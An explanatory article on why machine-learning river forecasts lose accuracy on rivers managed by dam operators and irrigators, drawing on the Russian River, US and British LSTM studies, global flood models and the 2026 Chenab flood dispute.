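# How AI predictive systems fail when their environment contains other decision makers

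## Where do other people's decisions enter a river forecast?

AI predictive systems are programs that learn from past records to estimate something nobody has observed yet, such as tomorrow's river flow or a patient's chance of recovery. They can be very accurate when their data describe the conditions that determine the outcome. But other people's decisions often affect the outcome too. A dam operator opens a gate or a doctor changes a treatment, and the forecaster may have no record of it. These people may later change how they make such decisions, and some of them read the forecast before they decide. Rivers are a good test case because hydrologists (scientists who study water on and under the land) can run the same model on rivers that people have hardly touched and on rivers that people manage daily.

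### One river, from rain to gauge

Coyote Valley Dam holds back water in Lake Mendocino, near the top of the Russian River basin in northern California. A basin is the land area whose rain and snowmelt drain to one point on a river. Some of the lake's water comes from outside the basin, through the Potter Valley Project, which belongs to the utility PG&E and diverts water from the Eel River. How much water reaches the lake therefore depends partly on decisions people make before it arrives.

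Sonoma Water, a regional agency, decides how much water to release while the lake is in its "water supply pool", and the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers decides once the water rises into the "flood control pool" above, according to Sonoma Water's *Current Water Supply Levels*. Each uses a release rule, a written or habitual policy for how much water to let out. The Corps' rule is a guide curve. *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, from the San Diego weather and water research centre CW3E, says this curve sets the lake's level during a flood and the releases soon afterwards that make room for the next storm. Sonoma Water has to meet legal minimum flows downstream, and through most of the summer and autumn reservoir releases control how much water the river carries.

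Towns and growers take water from the river below the dam. Vineyards irrigate in rotation, a few blocks at a time, but on a spring night near freezing almost every grower turns on overhead sprinklers at once, because a coat of ice protects the new buds. On April 20, 2008, this pumping cut the flow at the gauge near Hopland by 83 cubic feet per second (cfs), about 2.4 cubic metres per second, and left less than 180 cfs in the river. These figures come from the Upper Russian River Stewardship Alliance's *Russian River Frost Control Program* (2009), a plan by a growers' coalition that wanted to keep its right to pump. The drop stranded young steelhead trout on the gravel. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Biological Context of the Spring 2008 De-Watering Event* (2011) counts at least 20 such drops that spring, all in near-freezing air. It attributes the low flow beforehand to the dam's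 operators, who had cut releases to save water in a drought.

Weather data for that April include the dry spring and the cold nights but not the reduced release or the pumping, which also affected the gauge reading. NOAA's *Russian River near Hopland*, the official page for the gauge, has a standing note that reservoir operations affect the reading.

### The water balance of a reservoir

Over any period, the water in a reservoir obeys a simple account:

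$$\Delta S = I - R - W - E$$

Here $\Delta S$ is the change in storage, $I$ the inflow, $R$ the release to the river, $W$ the withdrawals that people take straight from the lake and $E$ the evaporation. The University of Texas at Austin's teaching slides, *GH -Rivers*, add a term for leakage into the ground. Engineers drop terms they don't need. Ploussard, Livengood and Kincic (2026), in *Modeling Gaps in Hydropower Cascading System Models*, reviewed 131 articles on chains of hydropower dams and found that fewer than a fifth counted evaporation or leakage. Their own standard version of the equation has no separate term for withdrawals. Leaving withdrawals out does little harm when scheduling turbines for a few days, but it could matter a great deal on an irrigated river in August.

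Even an accurate record of a reservoir's storage doesn't show how much water was released. In one July week Lake Mendocino lost 1,217 acre-feet (about 1.5 million cubic metres), so total outflow exceeded inflow by an average of about 88 cfs. An inflow of 50 cfs with an outflow of 138 would produce that loss, and so would an inflow of 150 with an outflow of 238, but the flow below the dam would be very different in the two cases.

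A model that runs on weather data has a fair basis for estimating evaporation and the inflow from local rain, but it has no data on imported water or reservoir releases. It has some basis for estimating withdrawals, because people use more water in hot, dry weather. The US Geological Survey's *Russian River Integrated Hydrologic Model* (2025) estimates demand from climate data and adds it to a model of reservoir operations. These estimates don't show who pumped on a given night.

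Detailed operating records exist for only a small share of dams. *ResOpsUS, a dataset of historical reservoir operations in the contiguous United States* (Steyaert, Condon and colleagues, 2022) contains daily histories for 679 major reservoirs, but the region has over 52,000 dams. Storage levels and release schedules are often not public for rivers in Great Britain and elsewhere (Ruparell, Yamazaki and colleagues, *Do reservoir-influenced gauges need explicit consideration in machine learning models?*).

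### How a neural network turns weather into streamflow

Streamflow is the volume of water passing a point on a river per unit of time, and a common tool for predicting it from weather is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. This is a neural network with an internal memory. (It has rivals: *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (2026) reports that a model built from physical processes matches deep-learning accuracy on three continents.) The LSTM takes in the weather one day at a time and carries forward a list of numbers, its memory cells. Each day it updates every cell and produces an output:

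$$s_t = f_t\, s_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(s_t)$$

The cell's value is $s_t$, and $g_t$ is new material computed from today's weather and yesterday's output. The three gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old value to keep, how much new material to add and how much of the result to pass on. A weighted sum of the outputs $h_t$ gives the predicted streamflow. Training adjusts the weights used to compute the gates until the predictions come close to the gauge records.

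This design suits rivers because their flow also depends on past weather. Snow builds up for months and melts in two weeks, and *NeuralHydrology* (2019) notes that a memory cell could in principle learn to mimic that kind of storage.

Researchers also give the network fixed attributes of each basin so that it can distinguish a steep granite basin from a flat clay one. *Continental-scale streamflow modeling of basins with reservoirs* (Ouyang, Lawson and colleagues, 2021) combines each day's weather with 30 attributes, including slope, soil, forest cover and dam storage. In a variant from *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning* (2019), the attributes feed only into the input gate, where they determine which parts of the network are active for a given basin. The weather controls what enters and leaves the memory.

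An LSTM can therefore learn a reservoir's release rule without being given it. If an operator fills the lake every spring and draws it down on a fixed schedule, the release depends on the season and past weather, and a memory cell can represent the water stored in the lake. The model has difficulty with decisions that past weather doesn't determine. Ouyang and colleagues list some of the missing inputs, including how much water is diverted, when farms use it, and the electricity prices that influence when a hydropower operator runs the turbines. They also left out recent gauge readings because they wanted long-term projections. Including yesterday's flow gives a forecaster indirect evidence of yesterday's decisions, but not of what growers will do tonight.

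### Scoring a forecast

Hydrologists mostly report two scores. The Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) compares the model's squared errors with those of a forecaster who always predicts the average flow:

$$\text{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (o_t - p_t)^2}{\sum_t (o_t - \bar{o})^2}$$

where $o_t$ is the observed flow on day $t$, $p_t$ the predicted flow and $\bar{o}$ the observed average. A perfect forecast scores 1, constant prediction of the average scores 0, and there is no lower limit.

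In an invented example, a gauge records 200, 220, 260 and 120 cfs on four days, an average of 200, and the last value is low because of pumping upstream. A model without data on the pumping predicts 210, 220, 240 and 200. Its squared errors add up to 6,900 and the squared departures from the average add up to 10,400, so the NSE is 1 − 6,900/10,400, or 0.34. If the model had predicted the fourth day exactly, the squared errors would add up to only 500 and the NSE would be 0.95. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one unrecorded decision to pump accounts for 6,400 of the 6,900.

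The Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE) splits the error into parts:

$$\text{KGE} = 1 - \sqrt{(r-1)^2 + (\alpha-1)^2 + (\beta-1)^2}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between predicted and observed flow, $\alpha$ is the ratio of their standard deviations and $\beta$ is the ratio of their averages. A perfect forecast again scores 1. In the example the KGE is 0.28, mainly because the predictions vary less than a third as much as the observed flow ($\alpha$ = 0.29). The correlation is good ($r$ = 0.93) and the average is only 9% too high. A score of 0 means different things on the two scales, because always predicting the average flow gives an NSE of 0 but a KGE of $1-\sqrt{2}$, or about −0.41 (Knoben, Freer and Woods, 2019).

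### Regulated rivers and reference basins

The degree of regulation measures how much dams could alter a river's flow. It is the total reservoir storage in a basin divided by the volume of water that leaves the basin in an average year. A value of 0.1 means the reservoirs can hold a little over a month of average flow. Ouyang and colleagues divided basins at this value because they reasoned that this much storage affects daily flow but cannot move much water from one season to another. Of the 3,557 US basins in their data, 610 had no dams, 1,762 had dams but were below 0.1, and 1,185 were at or above it.

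The degree of regulation is based on how much water reservoirs can hold, not on how people use them. A lake that its owners keep full for boating can therefore have the same degree of regulation as one that farmers empty every summer. The measure also excludes water pumped from rivers for frost protection.

Reference basins are at the other end. Researchers choose them because people have disturbed their flow very little. The best-known collection is CAMELS (Catchment Attributes and Meteorology for Large-Sample Studies; a catchment is a basin), with 671 basins across the United States. Even so, Ouyang and colleagues counted 344 CAMELS basins with a small degree of regulation and 32 with a large one, so more than half have some reservoir storage. The British counterpart, CAMELS-GB, does not select for low disturbance, and Ruparell and colleagues found 153 gauges in it with reservoirs upstream.

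Much of the evidence for neural networks in hydrology comes from rivers close to their natural state. *Towards Operational Streamflow Forecasting in the Limpopo River Basin* (2026), a study of a southern African basin with at least 345 dams, notes that the data-driven models that beat older methods have typically been trained and tested on naturalised flows, meaning flows without human effects. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how well they would forecast a river like the Limpopo.

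### Hidden decisions, changed rules and reactions

Moving a model from reference basins to managed ones is an example of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. Sometimes only the inputs change. The driest March on record may give a model unfamiliar weather, but the river still responds to weather in the same way. The relation between input and outcome can also change, so that the same weather produces a different flow. More varied weather data help only with the first kind of shift.

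A little notation shows how people change that relation while the physics stays put. Let $x$ stand for the weather and basin attributes, $y$ for the streamflow and $u$ for the decisions of operators and growers. What a weather-driven model learns is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_u p(y \mid x, u)\, p(u \mid x)$$

The factor $p(y \mid x, u)$ describes the physics, or how the river flows for given weather and gate settings. The factor $p(u \mid x)$ describes human behaviour, or how likely each decision is in that weather. The second factor causes three different problems.

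A **hidden decision** is a choice by another party that affects the outcome but is missing from the forecaster's data. Without knowing that choice, the model can only average over the possibilities. If growers pump 80 cfs on half of all near-freezing nights and nothing on the rest, the forecast with the lowest squared error is a drop of 40 cfs, which is wrong on every one of those nights.

Some hidden decisions do behave like ordinary noise, producing many small, unrelated errors that largely cancel. The growers' alliance describes irrigation on the Russian River as "self randomizing", because farms water at different times. Frost pumping has a common cause, so its errors occur together and in the same direction. Unlike noise, these errors would also shrink if forecasters had the pumping records. The California Land Stewardship Institute's *2025 Annual Report* lists frost pumping grower by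 grower, with hours and rates. Even these records could mislead a forecaster, because several growers pumped from ponds they had filled from the river at quieter times, and that water had left the river before the sprinklers came on.

**Changed rules** alter $p(u \mid x)$ itself. According to the State Water Board's *Frost Protection Regulation*, California adopted rules on frost pumping in this watershed in 2011, and they have covered the whole watershed below the dams since the 2015 season. A larger change came in May 2026, when a federal order cut water imports from the Eel River. Sonoma Water had judged how wet a year was with an index that depended on inflow to a lake in the Eel basin, and that index no longer described the Russian River. The state approved a temporary substitute based on storage in Lake Mendocino, according to *Current Russian River and Lake Mendocino Operations* from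 RRFC, a local water district.

When the people managing a river change a rule, the forecast errors this causes begin on a particular date and stay in the same direction, whereas random noise has the same spread from year to year. Training on a longer record can make these errors worse because it gives more weight to years under the old rule.

**Reactions to the forecast.** In the third case, the decision $u$ depends on the prediction $\hat{y}$, so $p(u \mid x)$ becomes $p(u \mid x, \hat{y})$. The forecast then partly causes its own error, which never happens with ordinary noise. Machine-learning researchers use the term performative prediction for cases where deploying a model changes the data it has to predict.

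The Russian River provides an example of both kinds of forecast. Water takes 8 to 12 hours to travel from Lake Mendocino to the Hopland gauge, so an operator who waits for the gauge to show frost pumping will release water too late. In 2009 growers began sending frost forecasts and expected pumping to the operators, who released extra water in advance. The growers' alliance reports that swings in flow fell from over 80 cfs the year before to about 20 cfs at similar levels of pumping, though elsewhere it gives a smaller reduction of "as much as 50%". If a forecast of the old drop at Hopland had prompted the release, the release would have made that forecast wrong.

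The frost came regardless of the forecast, because a forecast can affect an outcome only through someone who receives it and has the means to act. Nobody can warm the valley's air after hearing that the night will be cold, but a dam operator who reads a flow forecast can change the flow at Hopland by adjusting a gate. The same condition separates endogenous shift, which the model's own use causes, from exogenous shift, which has other causes. An extra release is endogenous for the forecaster whose warning the operator read, but exogenous for a university model that nobody at the dam has heard of.

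Whether an operator reacts to a forecast also depends on the release rule. The Corps wrote its original manuals for these lakes without modern rain and streamflow forecasts, and an operator who strictly follows a guide curve has little room to respond to a forecast. Lake Mendocino's manual changed in October 2025. CW3E reports that the lake was the first reservoir where the Corps formally wrote the use of forecasts into the rules.

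## How well do AI models forecast rivers controlled by dams and irrigation?

In 2021 Ouyang and colleagues ran an early large-scale test of LSTMs on rivers with dams. The test covered 3,557 US basins, 83% of which have dams. They trained one LSTM on all the basins, using weather and streamflow from 1990 to 1999, and had it predict daily flow from 2000 to 2009. The network received the actual weather, so weather forecast errors did not affect its predictions. Its median NSE across the basins was 0.74.

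Ouyang and colleagues had expected a lower score because the network had no record of reservoir releases. In the studies they reviewed, large-scale models that assumed a generic release rule for every reservoir seldom scored above 0.65. The US National Water Model had scored 0.62 on reference basins, where few human decisions affect the flow.

One of the 3,557 basins ends at the Hopland gauge on the Russian River and has a degree of regulation of 0.17. An earlier model had often scored below zero there, while the LSTM scored 0.88. The test years include April 2008, when frost pumping stranded young steelhead, but the network could have missed those drops in flow and still scored well. It predicts daily averages, which blur a few hours of pumping. NSE also squares the errors, so an error of 1,000 cfs on one day of a winter flood counts as much as missing a drop of 83 cfs about 145 times. A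 model can therefore score very well on a managed river by predicting storm flows accurately, and still be of little use for protecting fish from frost pumping.

### Training without dams

Ouyang and colleagues also trained an LSTM on about 300 undammed basins and tested it on several other groups of basins. They did the same with a network trained on basins with little storage. All the scores below are for 2000 to 2009.

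| Training basins | Test basins | Median NSE |
|---|---|---|
| Undammed | The same basins | 0.65 |
| Undammed | Other undammed basins | 0.51 |
| Undammed | Degree of regulation below 0.1 | −0.06 |
| Undammed | Degree of regulation 0.1 or more | −0.19 |
| Degree of regulation below 0.1 | Degree of regulation 0.1 or more | 0.18 |

The fall from 0.65 to 0.51 is due to moving the network to unfamiliar places. The score fell further, to −0.06, on basins with small dams, even though their reservoirs hold only about a month of average flow or less. On at least half of these basins, always predicting the average flow would have been more accurate than using the network.

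Ouyang and colleagues attribute all of that further fall to differences in how dammed and undammed basins behave, but some of the error could come from the network's inputs instead of from the dam operators. Dam storage was one of those inputs, and it was zero in every training basin, so the network had no basis for handling any other value. Reference basins are also unusual in ways unrelated to dams. A network trained on about 260 CAMELS basins had a median NSE of 0.60 on other CAMELS basins but failed badly on basins outside the collection, including those without dams.

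Adding dammed basins to the training data removed most of the problem. When Ouyang and colleagues trained on all the basins together, the median NSE was 0.72 for undammed basins, 0.79 for those with a small degree of regulation and 0.64 for those with a large one. (These networks had training data from the same basins they were tested on, which makes the task easier than in most rows of the table.)

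A British experiment isolates the effect of reservoirs more carefully. Ruparell and colleagues paired each of the 153 gauges in Great Britain that have reservoirs upstream with the nearest available gauge without one. They first excluded candidates where people withdrew more than 0.2 millimetres of water a day, measured as a depth over the whole basin. The two groups were closely matched in area, rainfall, soil and land cover, and each pair covered the same dates. They then trained one LSTM on the reservoir gauges, one on the others and one on both, and tested all three on roughly 23 pairs of gauges held back from training. The scores are medians over 90-day windows, and the bias is in millimetres per day.

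| Training gauges | Tested with reservoirs: NSE | KGE | Bias | Tested without reservoirs: NSE | KGE | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reservoirs | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.63 | −0.12 |
| Without reservoirs | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.75 | −0.03 |

The network trained only on natural rivers predicted about 10% too much water below reservoirs. An overestimate is expected where people draw water from the reservoir and more evaporates from its surface. The network trained only on rivers with reservoirs predicted too little water in natural rivers. Each network did about equally well on the kind of river it was trained on, so British rivers with a reservoir upstream were, on average, no harder to predict than natural ones, provided the training data included rivers like them.

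In Britain, leaving out reservoirs lowered the NSE from 0.74 to 0.57, a much smaller drop than in the United States. The British figure is probably the better estimate of how much accuracy models lose when they don't account for dams, because the pairs are neighbours with similar land and weather. But it comes from a small test set in a wet country with little irrigation.

Ruparell and colleagues also used integrated gradients to examine how the networks told the two kinds of river apart. This method moves each input from its average value to its actual value and adds up the resulting changes in the prediction. At reservoir gauges, the share of the basin that drains through a reservoir was among the three most influential attributes for the networks trained on reservoir gauges. It wasn't in the top ten for the network trained without them, which relied on soil attributes instead. The network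 trained on both groups relied on reservoir attributes at reservoir gauges and on rainfall and land cover elsewhere. The researchers also built this division into a Hydra-LSTM, which has a shared body and separate output sections for the two kinds of river, but it did no better than the ordinary LSTM trained on both.

### Storage, purpose and diversion

A little storage seems to make a river easier to predict. In the US data, basins with a degree of regulation between 0.05 and 0.1 had the highest scores, with a median NSE of almost 0.8, compared with 0.72 for basins with no dams. Ouyang and colleagues found dammed and undammed basins mixed together on the map, so the higher scores don't seem to come from small dams being concentrated in mountains, where the network does well anyway. They think a small reservoir flattens the sudden peaks in flow that are hard for networks to predict.

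Above 0.1, where operators can start to move water between seasons, the scores fall. Diversions lower them further:

| Degree of regulation | Median NSE without diversion | Median NSE with diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 and below 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 or more | 0.65 | 0.62 |

Large storage lowers the score by 0.13 or 0.14 here and diversion by only 0.02 or 0.03, but the data on diversion are crude. Ouyang and colleagues had no data on the volumes diverted, so they searched written remarks about each gauge for the words "diversion" or "divert". This method counts a basin with one farm ditch the same as a basin that loses half its river, so some differences could be very large even though the average is small.

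Basins whose reservoirs are mainly for recreation or water supply were the easiest to predict, perhaps because operators change the stored volume little from day to day. These basins make up 1,633 of the 2,901 dammed basins in this part of the analysis, which partly explains the good overall median. The same network might score lower in a country that built most of its dams for irrigation or electricity.

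Hydropower reservoirs, irrigation reservoirs, and ponds for farms, livestock and firefighting were especially difficult for the network. For the first two, it lacked the electricity prices and records of farm water use that would help explain the releases. Ouyang and colleagues also suspect that operators of large reservoirs had changed their policies over time, which would make a network trained on one decade less accurate when tested on the next.

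More surprisingly, the ponds gave the worst results of any purpose even where total storage was small. The choices of many separate pond owners may fail to average out because a dry spell makes them act at the same time, as frost does with growers. This group has only 66 basins, so the result is less certain than those for larger groups.

Some of the network's low score for irrigation is due to dry climate rather than to people's decisions, because farmers build irrigation reservoirs where rain is scarce. The network did poorly across the Great Plains, Texas and parts of California, and researchers had found the same regional pattern with reference basins. We can't tell how much of the low score is due to climate from the British pairs, because Britain has few dry basins. A matched comparison of irrigated and unirrigated rivers in the same dry region would be a much better test.

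### Global flood models

The largest systems now in use have the same kind of inputs. Google's flood service, FloodHub, relies on a model that takes 92 fixed attributes for each basin, including reservoir volume, reservoir area and irrigated area. Its daily inputs are all weather data. The model therefore has the size of a reservoir but no measure of how full it is, and its figure for irrigated area doesn't change with the season. *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, April 2026) reports tests of the model's second version on 1,223 basins around the world.

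Cohen and colleagues measured progress by how far ahead the new version could forecast before it became less accurate than the old version's estimate for the current day. This lead was six days in gauged basins, where the training data included the river's own flow in other years, and one day in ungauged basins, where the network had no flow record from the test site. The new version's median NSE for the current day was 0.83 in gauged basins, and withholding the local flow record typically lowered NSE by 0.12.

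Cohen and colleagues don't score regulated rivers separately, but they report that in ungauged basins, the new version improved less on the old one where lakes and reservoirs covered more of the land. They interpret this as less improvement in managed basins. The evidence is indirect because it concerns the gain between versions, not the accuracy of either, and because the lake measure includes natural lakes, which have no operator. Still, the result is what one would expect if local flow records matter more below dams. Those records reflect years of the operator's habits, which a network without them has to infer from attributes such as reservoir volume.

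Some of the gain behind the six-day figure may come from new local records rather than a better model. The number of gauges in the training data rose from 5,680 to 15,923 between versions. In a public review of *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (2026), Dai Yamazaki pointed out that some test basins may have been ungauged for the old version and gauged for the new one.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has its own global model, AIFL. Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (*AIFL*, 2026) trained it on 18,588 basins, using five daily weather variables and 203 fixed attributes, including the degree of regulation. On 2,003 basins from 2021 to 2024, it had a median NSE of 0.53 and a median of 0.66 on a variant of the KGE. Those scores are based on weather forecasts made one day ahead, so they aren't directly comparable with scores from tests that used observed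 weather. Taccari and colleagues also don't break the results down by degree of regulation. They note that models like theirs, which average all inputs over the whole basin, are poorly suited to representing individual dams.

Taccari and colleagues compared AIFL with Google's earlier model at the 1,218 test gauges the two models share. AIFL scored below zero on the KGE variant at 125 of them. Google's model also did poorly at 44 of those 125, but had moderate to high skill at the other 81. Both models depend on weather and fixed attributes, so if unrecorded human decisions had caused most of AIFL's failures, Google's model should have failed at most of the same gauges. Taccari and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Google's use of several rainfall sources. A very poor score on a managed river therefore isn't enough to show that the river's managers caused it.

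*When are AI models ready for deployment?* (Li, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known criticism of Google's system, and is mostly about how the earlier version's flood warnings were scored rather than about dams or irrigation. Google's researchers had counted a prediction as correct if the predicted and observed flows crossed their flood thresholds within two days of each other. They calculated the threshold for predicted flows from the model's output and the threshold for observed flows from the gauge. Li and colleagues used the observed threshold for both and required a match on the same day. By this standard, the model missed 94% of ten-year floods (those a river reaches once in ten years on average), and 93% of its warnings of such floods were false. Under Google's criteria, the figures were 66% and 68%. The model still outperformed GloFAS, the main global system it was built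 to improve on. Google's researchers commented on an earlier draft, and Li and colleagues thank them for helping to improve the paper's clarity and balance.

Li and colleagues mention human regulation as one reason local models often do better than global ones, but they don't test rivers with dams separately. Their point about thresholds could still matter on such rivers. A network that exaggerates every flood peak below a dam will also have a flood threshold that is too high, so the two errors can cancel and the warning can count as correct. The choice of threshold greatly affects AIFL's scores. For five-year floods, 14% of its warnings were false with separate thresholds, compared with 63% with the observed threshold alone.

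### Vyrnwy and Gwyfrai

Ruparell and colleagues examined two Welsh rivers that people control to very different degrees. At Vyrnwy, all the water from a 74-square-kilometre basin passes through one reservoir, which can hold about 40% of a year's average precipitation. The Gwyfrai at Bontnewydd has three reservoirs upstream, but they can hold only 2% of a year's precipitation, and less than half of the basin drains through them.

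At Gwyfrai, all the networks scored above 0.9 on NSE except the one without reservoir training, which predicted high flows at the right times but overestimated their size. Every network failed at Vyrnwy, where the river below the dam is nearly dry for most of the year apart from short, sharp releases. The networks predicted too much water in the dry periods and missed the timing of the releases. The preprint reports their scores inconsistently. Its text gives a range of −4.4 to −15.7 for the 90-day NSE, while a figure caption gives the highest NSE as 0.08. These numbers may refer to different periods, but even 0.08 is barely better than always predicting the average flow.

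The networks' errors in the amount of water were smaller than the lowest of these scores suggest. When a river hardly changes for 90 days, the variation that NSE divides by is close to zero, so even a small overestimate produces a very negative score. The missed releases are more serious for people downstream.

One reading of the two cases is that a network can learn regular operation from examples but not discretionary operation, where somebody decides each release for reasons that aren't in the data. Ruparell and colleagues favour a similar view, and attribute the releases at Vyrnwy to decisions about energy, conservation and water supply that can't be inferred from rain and temperature. The networks whose training included reservoirs overestimated the flow there by less than the one whose training didn't. They had apparently learned that little water flows below this kind of reservoir,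 but not when the operator would release more.

Gwyfrai is weak evidence for the claim about regular operation, because most of its water never passes through a reservoir and a network can score well there by predicting the natural flow. The British test gauges provide stronger evidence. Training on other reservoirs raised the median NSE from 0.57 to 0.74 at gauges whose records the network had never been given, so operators must have enough in common for habits at one dam to help predict another. The US results are consistent with this, since even basins with a large degree of regulation had a median NSE of 0.65 where there was no diversion.

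The evidence that models can't learn discretionary dam operation is also incomplete. Vyrnwy is only one reservoir, and the British networks used only the previous 90 days of weather. The lake can hold nearly five months of average precipitation, so much of the weather that determined how full it was fell outside that window. An operator who spills water whenever the lake is full is following a regular rule, but a network with a 90-day window could have trouble learning it. A longer window, such as the 365 days used by Google's model or the 180 used by AIFL, might help a network predict some of the releases at Vyrnwy, though not those that depend on electricity demand or a conservation target.

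Other evidence suggests that the input data limit forecasts more than the networks do. Ouyang and colleagues cite two earlier studies of individual reservoirs that gave neural networks measurements of inflow and storage. Both reported NSE values of about 0.85 or more for daily operation. These measurements help a network greatly because a reservoir's condition changes slowly, so yesterday's measurements are a good guide to today's. They also reflect the operator's past decisions, as recent gauge readings do. Without such information, more training can't bring the error below a certain minimum.

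### Other networks and other data

Some of the error on managed rivers comes from the model's design rather than from missing information about people's decisions. An ordinary LSTM can predict more water than fell as rain or snow, because nothing in its equations requires the amounts to balance. A mass-conserving LSTM requires all water that enters to either stay in storage or leave. *Assessing the Hydrologic Suitability of MC-LSTM for Reliable Streamflow Prediction* (Sahu and Sharma, 2026) compared the two designs on 51 Indian basins affected by people. In the more heavily affected group, the mass-conserving network had a median NSE of 0.69, against 0.62 for the ordinary one, which tended to underestimate high flows.

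This gain came from better accounting of water, not from new information about what operators did. It may not be specific to dams, because Sahu and Sharma grouped the basins with an index that combines dams and reservoir storage with cropland, built-up land and population. A basin with a large city and few dams could also rank as heavily affected. A water balance limits how much an operator can release over a season, but it doesn't determine the day of the release.

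The Colorado River basin is a harder setting, with large reservoirs, irrigation, water exports to other basins, and a climate that ranges from snowy mountains to desert. *Machine Learning Classification Strategy to Improve Streamflow Estimates in Diverse River Basins*, a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, found that one model for the whole region couldn't account for this variety. Pooling different kinds of river worked well in the US-wide and British studies, possibly because pooling depends on having many rivers of each kind, and a single region has fewer.

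Researchers in one study sorted river basins by predictability, hydrology and human influence, modelled each group separately, and added data that might stand in for human activity. The sorting made the data less complex, but land-cover records, which are updated infrequently, couldn't capture irregular reservoir releases. The researchers call for detailed release records from around the world. Ruparell and colleagues similarly expect that, for reservoirs like Vyrnwy, adding storage levels or demand schedules would improve predictions far more than changing the model again.

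## Can a model work out decisions that nobody recorded?

A forecaster without records of a dam's releases can still infer some of the operator's decisions from lake levels, downstream flow, and the habits of operators at similar dams. How much this evidence helps depends on how much of the river's variation the unrecorded decisions cause. That share also limits how accurate any forecast can be without information about those decisions.

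### The error floor

Let $X$ stand for everything the forecaster has, such as weather and basin attributes, and $Y$ for the streamflow. Let $m(X) = E[Y \mid X]$ be the average flow over all occasions with the same inputs. The error of any forecast $f(X)$ then has two parts:

$$Y - f(X) = [\,Y - m(X)\,] + [\,m(X) - f(X)\,]$$

Squaring this gives the two squares and a cross term. For any given $X$ the second bracket is a fixed number, while the first averages to zero, so the cross term averages to zero too. What remains is

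$$E[(Y - f(X))^2] = E[\text{Var}(Y \mid X)] + E[(m(X) - f(X))^2]$$

The last term can't be negative, so no forecast has a mean squared error below $E[\text{Var}(Y \mid X)]$. A forecaster achieves this minimum by always predicting $m(X)$.

Suppose that in the same weather an operator releases either 60 or 140 cubic metres per second (m³/s) with equal odds, and that the release is all the water in the river. In wetter or drier weather both options shift together and stay 80 apart. The forecast with the lowest squared error is 100, a flow that never occurs in that weather. It is wrong by 40 every day, so the error variance is 40², or 1,600. If the total variance of the flow is 2,500, the highest possible NSE over a long record is

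$$1 - \frac{1{,}600}{2{,}500} = 0.36$$

Neither a larger network nor more years of weather data can raise this limit, because they can only bring $f(X)$ closer to $m(X)$. A new kind of weather data would help only if it separated the days of 60 from the days of 140. For example, temperatures in a distant city might do so if the operator generates more electricity during heat waves there.

Evidence about the decision itself does lower the minimum error, but it has to be reliable to help much. If a clue identifies the right release with probability $q$, the remaining variance is $q(1-q) \times 80^2$. A clue that is right 70% of the time raises the maximum NSE from 0.36 to only 0.46, while one that is right 90% of the time raises it to 0.77.

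### Forecasts with two peaks

A forecaster can also give a probability for each possible flow instead of a single number. In the example, the correct distribution has one peak at 60 and another at 140. Its average is still 100, so it doesn't reduce the squared error, but it can be much more useful to someone making a choice.

If a riverside road floods when the flow passes 120 m³/s, a forecast of 100 m³/s suggests that the road will stay dry. A bell curve with the right average and spread gives a 31% chance of flooding, but the true chance is 50%. The curve also gives a 38% chance to flows between 80 and 120 m³/s, which never occur.

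The two peaks are visible only if the operator's options differ by more than $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error added by everything else that affects the flow. This assumes that the error is normally distributed and that the two options are equally likely. With options 80 apart, the peaks merge once $\sigma$ reaches 40. An operator who chooses freely anywhere between 60 and 140 produces a wide range of flows with no peaks.

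Some networks can already produce such forecasts. In *Uncertainty estimation with deep learning for rainfall–runoff modeling*, Klotz, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) built LSTMs that output a weighted mixture of simple distributions, so a forecast can have several peaks. They tested these networks on 531 CAMELS basins, where operators have little influence, so the results don't show how well the networks would identify a dam operator's options.

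### The Chenab flood of July 2026

Working out a decision afterwards is also hard, even when the river's flow was recorded. The Chenab flows past the Indian hydropower dams at Baglihar and Salal and into Pakistan, which measures its flow at Marala, near the border. On July 19, 2026, the Federal Flood Commission's *Daily Weather & Flood Situation Report* (2026) reported that the river was in low flood there and rising. The next day, Pakistan's Flood Forecasting Division predicted a high flood there, citing a strong monsoon system and a westerly wave, according to Pakistan Today's *Chenab may reach high flood level amid heavy rains* (2026).

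Pakistani politicians and officials then blamed India. In ARY News' *India weaponizes flood situation* (2026), the politician Sherry Rehman accused India of "water aggression". On July 24, Iqbal's *India releases water into Chenab river as flood risk rises in Pakistan* (2026) reported that officials accused India of releasing water without notice. The Punjab Irrigation Department said India had greatly increased the flow by opening all the gates of Salal Dam.

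India rejected the accusation the same day. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Randhir Jaiswal, called the rise "a direct consequence of intense monsoon rainfall" over Jammu and nearby catchments from July 20 to 23, according to The New Indian Express' *India rejects Pakistan's flood claims* (2026). Jaiswal pointed out that a July 22 advisory from Pakistan's own forecasters had attributed the flood to rain, and The Express Tribune's *High flood levels in River Chenab amid rainfall* (2026) describes the advisory the same way. He defended the lack of notice by saying the flow had never reached a level that calls for a special warning.

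These accounts are less contradictory than they sound. Heavy rain fills the pool behind a dam, and the operator opens the gates to let the water through. Over a few hours, when evaporation and withdrawals hardly matter, the water balance gives

$$R - I = -\Delta S$$

A dam therefore adds water to a flood only while it releases more than it receives, which lowers its storage. Open gates don't show whether this is happening. One would need a record of the inflow or of the pool's level.

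The flow at Marala can't replace that record. Suppose an operator drains 10 million cubic metres from a pool in six hours, adding about 460 m³/s, or 16,000 cfs. The Express Tribune gives a flow of 128,000 cfs at Marala, so the release would be about an eighth of the total. To detect it, a forecaster would subtract the flow expected from rain alone, about 112,000 cfs, from the measured flow. A 15% error in that estimate would be about 17,000 cfs, slightly more than the release.

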